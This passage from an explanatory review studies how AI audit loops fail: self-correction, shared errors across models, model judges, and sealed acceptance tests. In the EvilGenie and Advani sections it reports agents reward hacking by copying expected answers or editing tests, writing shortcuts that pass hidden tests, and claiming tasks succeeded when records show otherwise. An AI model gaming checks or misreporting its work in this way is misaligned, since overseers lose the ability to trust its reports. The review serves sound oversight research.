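| 3 | Compare the summary with a progress file based on it, and mark the total "verified" | Two documents that agree, and a new verification date | 7,000 | 3,000 |
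| 4 | Copy the last 3,000 addresses and propose deleting the old database | A complete total, a sound log and three earlier approvals | 10,000 | 6,000 |

The first audit could have caught the fault from the log, so its approval is an ordinary mistake. By the second audit, the exit code is missing from the material under review, so reading that material more carefully would not recover it. The third audit includes apparent confirmation that adds no new evidence. By the fourth, the claim is part of a larger total, and the auditor would have to break down that total to find it.

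Errors seem to become harder to spot as later work builds on them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 errors in a chain of four agents that analysed company finances, turning raw facts into calculated figures and then into prose. GPT-4o, an older model, detected 72.0% of the errors after the first stage but 50.9% after the fourth.

In the example, counting the rows in the new database would expose the fault after any of the four cycles. After the first three, the agent could still copy the missing addresses from the old database. If the loop acts on the fourth approval and deletes the old database, the count will still show that 4,000 addresses are missing, but the agent will have nowhere to get them from.

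## Why do models miss errors in their own work, and does a second model help?

An auditor can approve faulty work even when it has all the evidence it needs, especially if it is the same model that did the work. The usual remedy is to add a second model, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

### Self-correction without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them. A model answered a question, criticised its answer and answered again, without being told whether the first answer was right. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 maths problems.

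Huang and colleagues found that some earlier papers reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop. The loop ended as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 84.3% with this method, but the method has little practical use because it requires already having the answers.

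One round of review lowered the maths accuracy of Llama-2, another model of the time, from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on how the researchers worded the request.

Newer models often check their work before they answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from two older families. Agents can also run code and see what happens, which gives them information that the models in the 2023 experiment lacked.

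### What agents find when they check

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies ten agents that work through a computer's command line. In one example, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. When it tests the script on a sample address, the error message shows that the script has misread part of the address as the database's name. The agent fixes the script and tests it again.

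To score such checks, the researchers needed to know whether the work was correct at the time of each check. They used language models to find the point in each run's log where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official test on the result.

| Measure | What it is | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Share of complete solutions that the agent checks | 99.5% |
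| Outcome rate | Share of checks that give a usable result | 99.4% |
| Detection rate | Share of wrong solutions in which the check finds an error | 61.4% |
| Error-signal precision | Share of reported errors where the solution is in fact wrong | 92.7% |
| Correct pass rate | Share of correct solutions that pass the check | 90.3% |
| Pass reliability | Share of passing solutions that are in fact correct | 51.5% |
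| Repair rate | Share of detected errors that the agent goes on to fix | 49.4% |

The agents almost always checked their work, and they were usually right when they reported an error. But they missed nearly 39% of the wrong solutions, and almost half of the solutions that passed were wrong. The averages imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were correct, and that a pass raised the chance to about 52%. A loop that stopped at the first pass would still deliver a faulty result about half the time.

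Detecting an error didn't guarantee a repair either. Of every 100 wrong solutions, the agents detected about 61 and repaired about 30. The repair rate ranged from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest.

Even so, the agents' success rate was 25.4 percentage points higher at the end of the run than at the first complete solution. This is the opposite of the 2023 result, most likely because the command line returned real error messages. Some of the gain may have come from further work unrelated to the checks. All ten agents also ran inside the same surrounding program, which may have encouraged them to check.

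Training can improve this kind of checking. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model attempt a task and a stronger one check and repair the result. Training three weaker models on the stronger model's part of the work raised their success rates by 9.7 to 16.9 points. That was 4.5 to 8.6 points more than they gained from training on complete demonstrations by the stronger model, perhaps because those demonstrations contained the stronger model's mistakes rather than the weaker models' own.

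### Why checking can lower accuracy

A check does harm when it leads a model to change answers that were right. Suppose a share *c* of the first answers is correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and specificity, *S*, is the share of correct answers that it leaves alone. These are one minus the miss rate and one minus the false-stop rate. If a flagged wrong answer becomes right with probability *g*, and a flagged correct answer becomes wrong with probability *b*, accuracy changes by

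(1 − *c*)*Rg* − *c*(1 − *S*)*b*.

Using an answer key to stop the loop makes *S* equal to 1, so the second term disappears and accuracy can't fall. Without the key, a better model starts with more correct answers that a check could spoil and fewer wrong ones it could fix, so a check that raises a weak model's accuracy could lower a strong model's.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) measured both kinds of change in eight models with up to 120 billion parameters. In its system, Thought-ICS, a model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges the answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it identifies the first faulty step and starts again from the step before. The system improved accuracy by 20% to 40% when answers were checked against an answer key instead. The table shows the results when the models judged their own answers,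 either once or nine times per round.

| When the model tries again | Recall | Specificity | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its single check objects | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks objects | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine checks object | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine checks object | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

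No rule achieved both high recall and high specificity. Requiring nine objections protected most of the correct answers but let through 65.3% of the wrong ones.

Samanta and colleagues conclude that every rule breaks more answers than it fixes. However, one of the last two columns is a share of the correct answers and the other is a share of the wrong ones, so a single check lowers accuracy only if more than about 36% of the first answers are correct. In their figures, accuracy mostly fell over successive rounds, so the conclusion holds for these models and tasks, but it would not hold for every starting accuracy.

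Recall rose with each round while specificity fell sharply. Part of that fall is probably a selection effect, because correct answers that the model easily recognises leave the loop early, and those that remain are harder for it to recognise.

Most of the damage happened in runs that ended without approval. When the model judged an answer wrong but could not find a faulty step, the system had turned 51.3% of the initially correct answers into wrong ones. The figure was 77.4% when the model ran out of rounds and 2.5% when it finally approved its answer. Going back to the first answer in the two unapproved cases turned the overall loss into a small gain in nearly every round.

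### Agents that write their own tests

A worker can also influence its audit by writing the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the agent could rewrite both its program and the tests that scored it. The researchers measured how well the programs played in a hidden evaluation, where the game sometimes behaved differently, for example by repeating the previous move.

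Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 of them played worse than a player choosing moves at random. GPT-5.5's Seaquest program got a perfect score on the model's own tests but scored zero in the hidden evaluation.

This can happen without cheating, because an agent that misunderstands how the game behaves can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. Guo and colleagues separately tried two rules, one forbidding agents to weaken their tests and the other requiring each new program to beat a trivial one. In the game Breakout, each rule led to worse play than having no rule for four of the six models tested.

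Their own remedy, a sealed acceptance test called SEAL, lets the agent keep its tests but takes the final decision away from it. SEAL compares the new program with the current one in games that the agent cannot see. If the current program scores *b* and the new one scores *c*, the system accepts the new one when *c* ≥ *b* − *δ*, where *δ* is a small allowance. The design has four conditions:

| Condition | What it prevents |
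|---|---|
| The system chooses the test games and their settings | The agent choosing easy cases |
| The agent never sees the games, settings or scores | The agent adapting its program to the audit |
| The agent learns only "accept" or "reject" | The score becoming a target |
| After a rejection, the system keeps the current program and tests | A worse program replacing a better one |

In Breakout, SEAL improved the average result for all six models. Gemini-3-Flash rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5, and GPT-5.5 rose from 7.4 to 15.2. Revealing the audit scores to the agents helped none of the models and lowered the average for five of the six. Each average covers only three runs, and some runs differed widely.

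It is less clear how much of the gain came from the sealed test itself. In a smaller comparison with four models, every condition had the same number of new programs to consider. The average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the system used the agents' own tests to decide but kept the old version after a rejection, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the improvement in this comparison therefore came from keeping the old version. SEAL had a larger lead over this alternative in the main Breakout experiment, but the number of programs was not equal there.

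The sealed test was also sometimes wrong. In one run, it accepted a new program that scored higher than the previous one in the audit (14.2, up from 12.7) but lower in the hidden evaluation (13.8, down from 17.6). SEAL can preserve a good program only if the agent finds one. In Pong, two of four models stayed at the lowest possible score with or without SEAL.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any acceptance rule that uses only what the agent can see. Let *P*₊ and *P*₋ be the probability distributions of this evidence when the new program is sound and when it is worse. If *f* is the false-stop rate and *m* the miss rate, then

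*f* + *m* ≥ 1 − TV(*P*₊, *P*₋),

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Any rule accepts a program when the evidence falls in some set, and *f* + *m* is one minus the difference between the two probabilities of that set. If sound and faulty programs look the same to the agent, TV is zero and the rule is no more informative than a coin toss.

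### Does a different model make a better auditor?

Models sometimes miss errors in their own work that they could recognise in text from another source. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when the text came from outside. This suggests that a fresh session or a different model might catch more.

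Lu and colleagues compared these options using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured verifier gain, which is how much accuracy rises when a system keeps asking a model for new solutions until the auditor accepts one. If 60% of the model's solutions are right, and 75% of those the auditor accepts are right, the verifier gain is 15 percentage points.

On average, the gain from checking was smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked those of other models in the same family, and largest across families. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from other families. Models were also more likely to approve a wrong solution when its wording was closer to that of their own solutions.

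The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using an auditor from another model family, because the auditors checked different work. A model that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. When a strong model checks other families, many of the solutions come from weaker models, which have more room to improve and may make more obvious mistakes. Strong models also tend to check their work while solving a problem, so the remaining errors are ones they have already missed.

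A better test gives different auditors the same work. Song (2026) did this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude, in either the original conversation or a fresh session, and three models from other companies.

A fresh session barely improved Claude's overall F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not score significantly higher than Claude did in a fresh session, and the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude.

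One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the second model may have helped because it was better at the task rather than because it made different mistakes.

The records of the Claude reviews are also weaker than those of the other reviews. A Claude session transcribed the reviews without keeping the raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

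### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Researchers measure shared errors in several ways, and the results are easy to misread. Suppose two models each get 20 of the same 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on ten questions and give the same wrong answer on eight of those.

- When both are wrong, they agree 80% of the time (8 of 10).
- Of the questions that at least one gets wrong, they give the same wrong answer on 27% (8 of 30). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses this measure.
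- If one model audits the other by answering each question itself and comparing answers, its miss rate is 40% (8 of 20).

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because there were few options to choose from, and some may come from mistakes in the answer key.

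The same paper found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of the vote's lower score, but the vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though among 15 models, at least one will often pick the right option by luck.

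Better models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. The second paper also found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

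Models from different companies can make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Confidence does not reliably reveal a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and the wrong answers GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models generally came with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

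Engineers studied a similar problem in software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the result that most of the programs give. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately do this. Working independently, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

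*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that programs written by coding agents failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake, even though different agents had written them in different languages. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an angle greater than 90 degrees.

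Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. A vote can easily overrule one bad program, but it fails when two of the three share a mistake. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied shared failures across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Two programs that fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests should share about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures if they fail independently. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than this.

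In that study, voting among three programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 90%. This was 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27%. Asking for unconventional solutions barely changed how often programs failed together. Giving several copies of one model different instructions may therefore do little to make their audits independent.

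The independence formula treats all tests as equally difficult, so some of the shared failures reflect hard tests. The reason for a shared failure makes little difference to an audit, because the fault goes undetected whether the models share a misconception or the problem is hard for both.

A second model can still help even if it shares many of the first model's errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing answers by agreement among different models was better at finding correct ones than having a model judge its own candidates, on all seven sets of problems. Different models also disagreed about three proofs in the proof-search system described earlier.

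### Where checking is easier than solving

Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires reading each row, column and box. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths problems than with questions that depend on factual knowledge. A model that doesn't know a fact when answering a question usually won't know it when checking the answer. But even on tasks where answers are easier to check, models gained little from checking their own solutions.

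The best result for same-model checking comes from a system that writes mathematical proofs. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls, but the checks often missed subtle flaws. They blamed the model's tendency to accept its own style of reasoning. In the later system, the checker sees only the problem and the finished proof. It compares the problem statement word by word with the original, verifies the citations and then examines the argument step by step.

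In one set of runs with the later system, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs. It accepted 17 of 214, and mathematicians confirmed all 17. This casts doubt on An and colleagues' explanation for their early failures, because using the same model in both roles did not prevent reliable approvals. The narrower checks may explain the improvement, or GPT-5.5 may be a better checker than the model in the early attempts.

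With only 17 approvals, the true share of accepted proofs that are faulty could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't measure false stops, since some of the 197 rejected proofs may have been correct.

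## Is the limit the auditor's ability or what it can see?

A proof is easy to audit in one respect, because everything that makes it right or wrong is on the page. By contrast, an auditor can read every line of a redesigned web page and still not know whether it will attract customers. This difference matters to an operator deciding what to fix, because a more capable model may notice errors that a weaker one overlooked but still can't read facts that are missing from its material.

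Park and Choi tried to find out which of these problems causes false approvals. They kept the worker and its task the same and changed only the auditor.

### A sign-up page and a counter out of reach

The worker was the agent that edited a web page to win simulated sign-ups. After each change, the simulator measured four properties of the page: whether there was a clear sign-up button, how much data a browser had to load, how many steps the sign-up took and how long the text was. It combined these properties, *x*₁ to *x*₄, into the probability that a visitor signs up, which has the general form

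*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Xu's account of video judges, *b* is a constant, and each weight *w* sets how much a property helps or hurts. The simulator used the same random numbers for its visitors throughout a run, so the count could change only if the page changed.

Park and Choi put the agent and the simulator on separate networks with no route between them to keep the agent from reading or altering the count. The simulator could read the agent's page, but it kept its counts on its own network.

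Park and Choi tested this separation before every run with a secret string stored on the simulator's network. A supervising computer had to fetch the string, which proved that the server was running. The agent then had to fail to fetch it, even with the exact address, and fail to read the counts through its own file system. After every cycle, a program searched the agent's output and files for the string and never found it. These tests would not reveal every trick, such as an agent putting instructions for the model judge in the page, though Park and Choi saw no sign of that.

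They compared three auditors:

| Auditor | What it used | When it approved a change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent's own account | Whenever the agent had edited files and given a reason |
| Model judge | The agent's summary, the full text of the files, the differences from the live page and the judge's earlier verdicts | When it judged the change to be an improvement |
| Sign-up count | The simulator's measurement | Only when the count rose |

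The judge was a stronger model than the worker. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions can make a page too heavy.

Each run lasted six cycles, and each auditor had three runs, for 54 cycles in all. An approved change went live, and a rejected one was replaced by the last approved version. Either way, the agent received the verdict and some feedback. The simulator recorded the effect of every proposal, even in runs where the auditor could not see the count.

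### What the auditors approved

The agent had reported all 54 changes as improvements, but 30 of them (56%) either brought no gain or caused a loss. By chance, each auditor reviewed ten such changes and eight real gains. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. The page started at an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Auditor | Changes without a gain that it approved | Gains that it rejected | Highest count, average | Final count, average |
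|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Sign-up count | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge approved nine changes, and four of them (44%) lowered the count. It also rejected 37.5% of the changes that raised the count, so it was not simply too lenient. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, and the count fell by 23. It also approved a short customer endorsement above the sign-up button, and the count fell by 10. The reasons for both approvals would pass as ordinary web design advice.

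A continue verdict from the judge lowered the chance that a change was useless or harmful from 56% to 44%. The judge approved 4 of 10 bad changes and 5 of 8 good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Park and Choi describe the judge as leaning in the right direction in one part of the paper and as effectively blind to the direction of the count in another, and their sample is too small to show which is true.

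The auditor that used the count also told the agent how much each change had gained or lost, which might have helped the agent choose its next change. Park and Choi therefore did three more runs in which the agent learned only whether each change had passed. The final count averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. The results of individual runs overlapped widely, so the numbers don't seem to have been the main source of the advantage, but three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

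### From 33 sign-ups to 104, and back to 91

One run with the self-report auditor shows how the agent's claims stopped being true. Every change in the table received a continue verdict.

| Cycle | What the agent changed | Sign-ups afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps that came before the sign-up | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a headline about benefits and a clear button | 95 |
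| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added endorsements above the button | 98 |
| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | 91 |

The original page had large, obvious flaws, so the agent's first sensible-sounding changes improved it. After fixing those flaws, the agent kept making changes that sounded just as sensible but made the page worse.

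The page still ended with almost three times as many sign-ups as it had at the start, but it lost 13 sign-ups after the third cycle because of the false approvals. Across the three runs with the self-report auditor, the final result was on average 19% below the best the agent had reached.

### The same judge with a visible specification

If missing evidence was the cause, the judge should do well when it can check success in the files. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, in which the page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. All three auditors had this list of requirements.

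The judge made no false approvals. It approved every change that met a further requirement and rejected the rest, most of which were harmless additions to a page that already met all five requirements. The self-report auditor again approved every change, and half of those changes added nothing. Having the evidence available did not help because this auditor never looked at it.

An earlier version of the test cut off part of the judge's input, and 17% of the judge's approvals were false. That figure fell to zero when Park and Choi gave the judge the full text, the differences between versions and its own earlier verdicts.

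The contrast between the two tasks is striking, but they differ in more than what the judge could see. Checking five listed items is much easier than predicting how visitors will behave. The judge on the first task could also see all four properties that the simulator measured, since it had the files and could count the words or calculate the page size. It didn't know the weights. It lacked knowledge of how visitors respond, which is different from lacking a record of something that had already happened.

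*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly distinguishes between evidence about the outside world that is absent from the judge's text and facts that the judge does not know. In both cases, the paper recommends that the judge get the missing information before it decides. An experiment could test this directly by showing Park and Choi's judge the measured sign-ups on the first task. If its false approvals then disappeared, the difficulty of the task could not explain them.

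### How far does the result go?

The design guarantees the zero in the last row of the results table, as Park and Choi acknowledge. That auditor approves a change only when the count rises, so the live page can never get worse by that count. The informative results are the errors of the other two auditors, which the design did not fix in advance.

The simulator also made the count more reliable than it would be on a real website. Suppose a change to a page lowers the true sign-up rate from 100 to 94 per 1,000 visitors, and two separate groups of 1,000 visitors see the old and new versions. The new page would still get more sign-ups by chance nearly a third of the time. An auditor that approved any rise would then make false approvals too, and it would reject many small improvements.

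Park and Choi changed the definition of their main measure. Their registered draft counted an approval as false only when sign-ups stayed the same. Every bad change that the self-report auditor and the judge approved had reduced sign-ups, so under the old definition all three auditors would have had a rate of zero. The new definition also includes losses, which makes more sense because approving a loss is a worse error than approving a change that does nothing. Park and Choi report the change and give both sets of figures. They wrote down their hypotheses before the experiment but did not complete the step that would have locked the document.

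A more important question is whether the sign-up count was a good measure of the site. In one run the agent removed the step that verified email addresses. The judge rejected the change because it would increase the number of unverified sign-ups. The sign-up count rose by 7, so the rejection counted as an error, even though many site owners would agree with it.

The other two gains that the judge rejected came from page rewrites that it suspected of breaking links. These rewrites raised the count by 15 and 16, but none of the simulator's four properties records whether a link works, so the increases don't show that the judge was wrong. All three of its rejected gains are therefore open to dispute. The gain of 9 in the third cycle of the run above also came from removing a verification step.

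The false approvals depend on the simulator too. It penalised heavier pages and gave no credit for endorsements, so an agent that added endorsements was bound to lose sign-ups if they made the page heavier. Park and Choi reply that real website tests often have similar results, and that by some reports about two thirds of ideas experts find plausible fail to help. They claim only that the gap between the auditors exists, and don't expect it to be the same size in other settings.

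The experiment does not fully support the paper's conclusion that a better judge would not be enough. It used only one judge, and the paper does not name the model. The self-report auditor is a rule that trusts the agent, so it can't serve as the weaker judge in a comparison of ability. A model with more knowledge of how people use websites might have predicted the effects better.

### Judges that had a log and still missed failures

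Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested a wider range of judges on tasks whose outcome a program can check. The paper studies false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the computer's records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of one.

Most of the runs came from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed, and Advani classified 616 of the failures as false successes. False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in a set of telecom tasks where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the lower figure, but the figure is based on 15 cases in a single domain that also differs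 in other ways.

Five models then read logs of the agents' messages and tool calls and judged whether each task had succeeded. Advani scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows three of the conditions.

| Judge | Full log | Log without the agent's closing message | Full log with the task specification |
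|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

Asking the judges to use a checklist or read the log step by step did not help much either, and the best score in any condition was 0.640. The specification listed the actions the agent should have taken, so a judge could have compared that list with the log. The task resembles Park and Choi's second one, but here the judges did badly.

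On full logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 without the specification and 0.632 with it, which suggests that the specification helps a little, although the difference could be due to chance. Advani instead compares the 0.632 with a score of 0.640, which came from a prompt without the specification or the log's closing message, and concludes that judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it". Still, 0.632 is a poor score for a judge that had the list of expected actions.

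The logs may not always have held the details the judges needed. An appendix describes a log format that cuts each tool's inputs to 200 characters and its results to 300. If the judges read logs in this format, the cut text could have included the evidence of a wrong date or a missing item.

Simple classifiers trained on labelled runs scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data, so the logs did contain useful signs of failure. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, one of these classifiers caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

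A classifier can learn which wording tends to accompany failure without determining whether a particular refund happened. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. The classifiers' success therefore doesn't prove that a judge could have worked out the answer from each log.

Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 in a second benchmark, AppWorld, where the judges saw only the sequence of commands that the agent sent to various apps. That score is weak evidence about false approvals, because all 200 runs in the test had failed and the score measured whether the judges could tell agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A perfect judge would have called every run a failure and scored 0.5.

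The judges were mostly older and weaker than the agents they assessed, which included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer judges might do better, and so might judges that can see how the task ended. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested general-purpose models as judges of 292 runs by web-browsing agents, showing them the agent's steps and the text of the final page. Between 77% and 89% of the runs they approved had succeeded. Since about two thirds of the runs had failed, this implies that no judge approved more than about 9% of the failures. The judges were overcautious, recognising only 35% to 65% of the successes. They were also poor at detecting unwanted side effects, which may not appear on the final page.

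### Judges that caught cheating in code

Judges did much better in Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025). The paper studies reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and the files that would test their solutions. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. A model judge read the problem and the finished program, then decided whether the agent had cheated.

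On problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no known errors. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. Gabor and colleagues call such judges highly effective, and Park and Choi say the result confirms that a judge can work well when the evidence is in the text.

There were very few cases of cheating to catch. The paper reports 12 cheating solutions among 308, but its rates for each kind of problem add up to 11, and only four of those were on clear problems. A judge that missed half of all such cheating would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. People reviewed only the solutions that a judge or an automatic test had flagged, plus a sample of the others, so the count could leave out cheating that every detector missed.

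The other seven cases were on problems whose tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers. Each of the seven judges missed two or three of these. GPT-5 missed two, both on a problem with an incorrect test, where copying the expected answer can look like an honest mistake. The judges had not seen the tests, so they could not detect the copying by comparing the answers with the tests. These misses fit Park and Choi's explanation better than the successes do, because strong and weak judges failed alike when the evidence was missing.

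Ability did matter on the clear problems. GPT-3.5, the oldest judge, missed four cases that GPT-5 caught. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble with larger programs, citing a study in which judges did substantially worse on changes to full software projects than on short programming problems. Evidence in a large project can be hard to find even when the judge has access to it.

Outside evidence was also incomplete in this experiment. Some tests were hidden from the agents and run afterward. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem but passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. Only an auditor that read the code could have discovered this.

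### Does visibility explain the different results?

Under Park and Choi's boundary condition, a competent judge is sufficient when it can verify success from the text it is given. This fits their own two tasks and most of the EvilGenie results. It does not fit Advani's results unless the shortened logs hid the deciding details in most cases. The evidence supports the weaker rule that a judge needs access to the deciding facts but can still fail when it has them.

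GPT-4o served as a judge in both Advani's and Gabor and colleagues' studies. It did no better than guessing on the full customer-service logs but missed only one case of cheating on the clear programming problems. Because the model was the same, its ability can't explain the difference. A judge can find a copied answer in a program, but to catch a false success it may have to notice that an action is missing from a long log. The judges in Advani's study also read the agents' confident messages, and earlier experiments showed how easily auditors can take such claims as evidence. However, removing the closing message helped only a little, so the agents' claims explain at most part of the difference.

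*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers agents that operate mobile phones, also found that missing and misread evidence can cause opposite errors. On its hardest cases, judges wrongly rejected some finished tasks because the change, such as an item deleted from a database, was not visible on the screen. They wrongly approved other tasks because the final screen looked right, or because they overlooked a condition such as "cheapest" or a specific date. Better access to the phone's data would help with the first kind of error, but in the second kind the judges had missed something in the task itself.

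*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of ability and visibility. Three judges looked for errors in the same model-written text, with and without the source it was supposed to follow. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one example, a system told a user that its documents did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found no errors in three attempts. When the judge also saw the documents, it pointed to a price range in the first document.

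Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on one large collection of claims. Balanced accuracy equals 1 − (*m* + *f*)/2, where *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-stop rate, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Providing the source therefore made about ten times as much difference as choosing the best judge over the worst. Price is a rough measure of ability, and Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they wrote down and tested met their own standard, but the source had a large effect on the scores of all three judges.

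Seeing the source removed about half of the auditor's combined error, but its miss rate and false-stop rate still added up to between 41 and 45 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a system acts on the judge's complaints. On a set of tasks with precise instructions, the system's first answers met 84% of the requirements. When it revised them using complaints from a judge that had seen none of the task, they met only 70%. The system reached 87% when it was told only to revise, and 90% when given an accurate list of the requirements it had missed. Hiding the whole task is extreme, but a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements lowered the score nearly as much. A poorly informed auditor in an audit loop can make sound work worse by sending it back for revision.

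## Why do repeated audits not make up for a weak one?

When an auditor misses three faults in ten, running it repeatedly often protects less than multiplying the miss rates together suggests. A loop that audits every cycle already repeats the audit, so a persistent fault has to get past the same auditor each time. The numbers below are invented for illustration, except those from a named paper.

### Ten audits of the same fault

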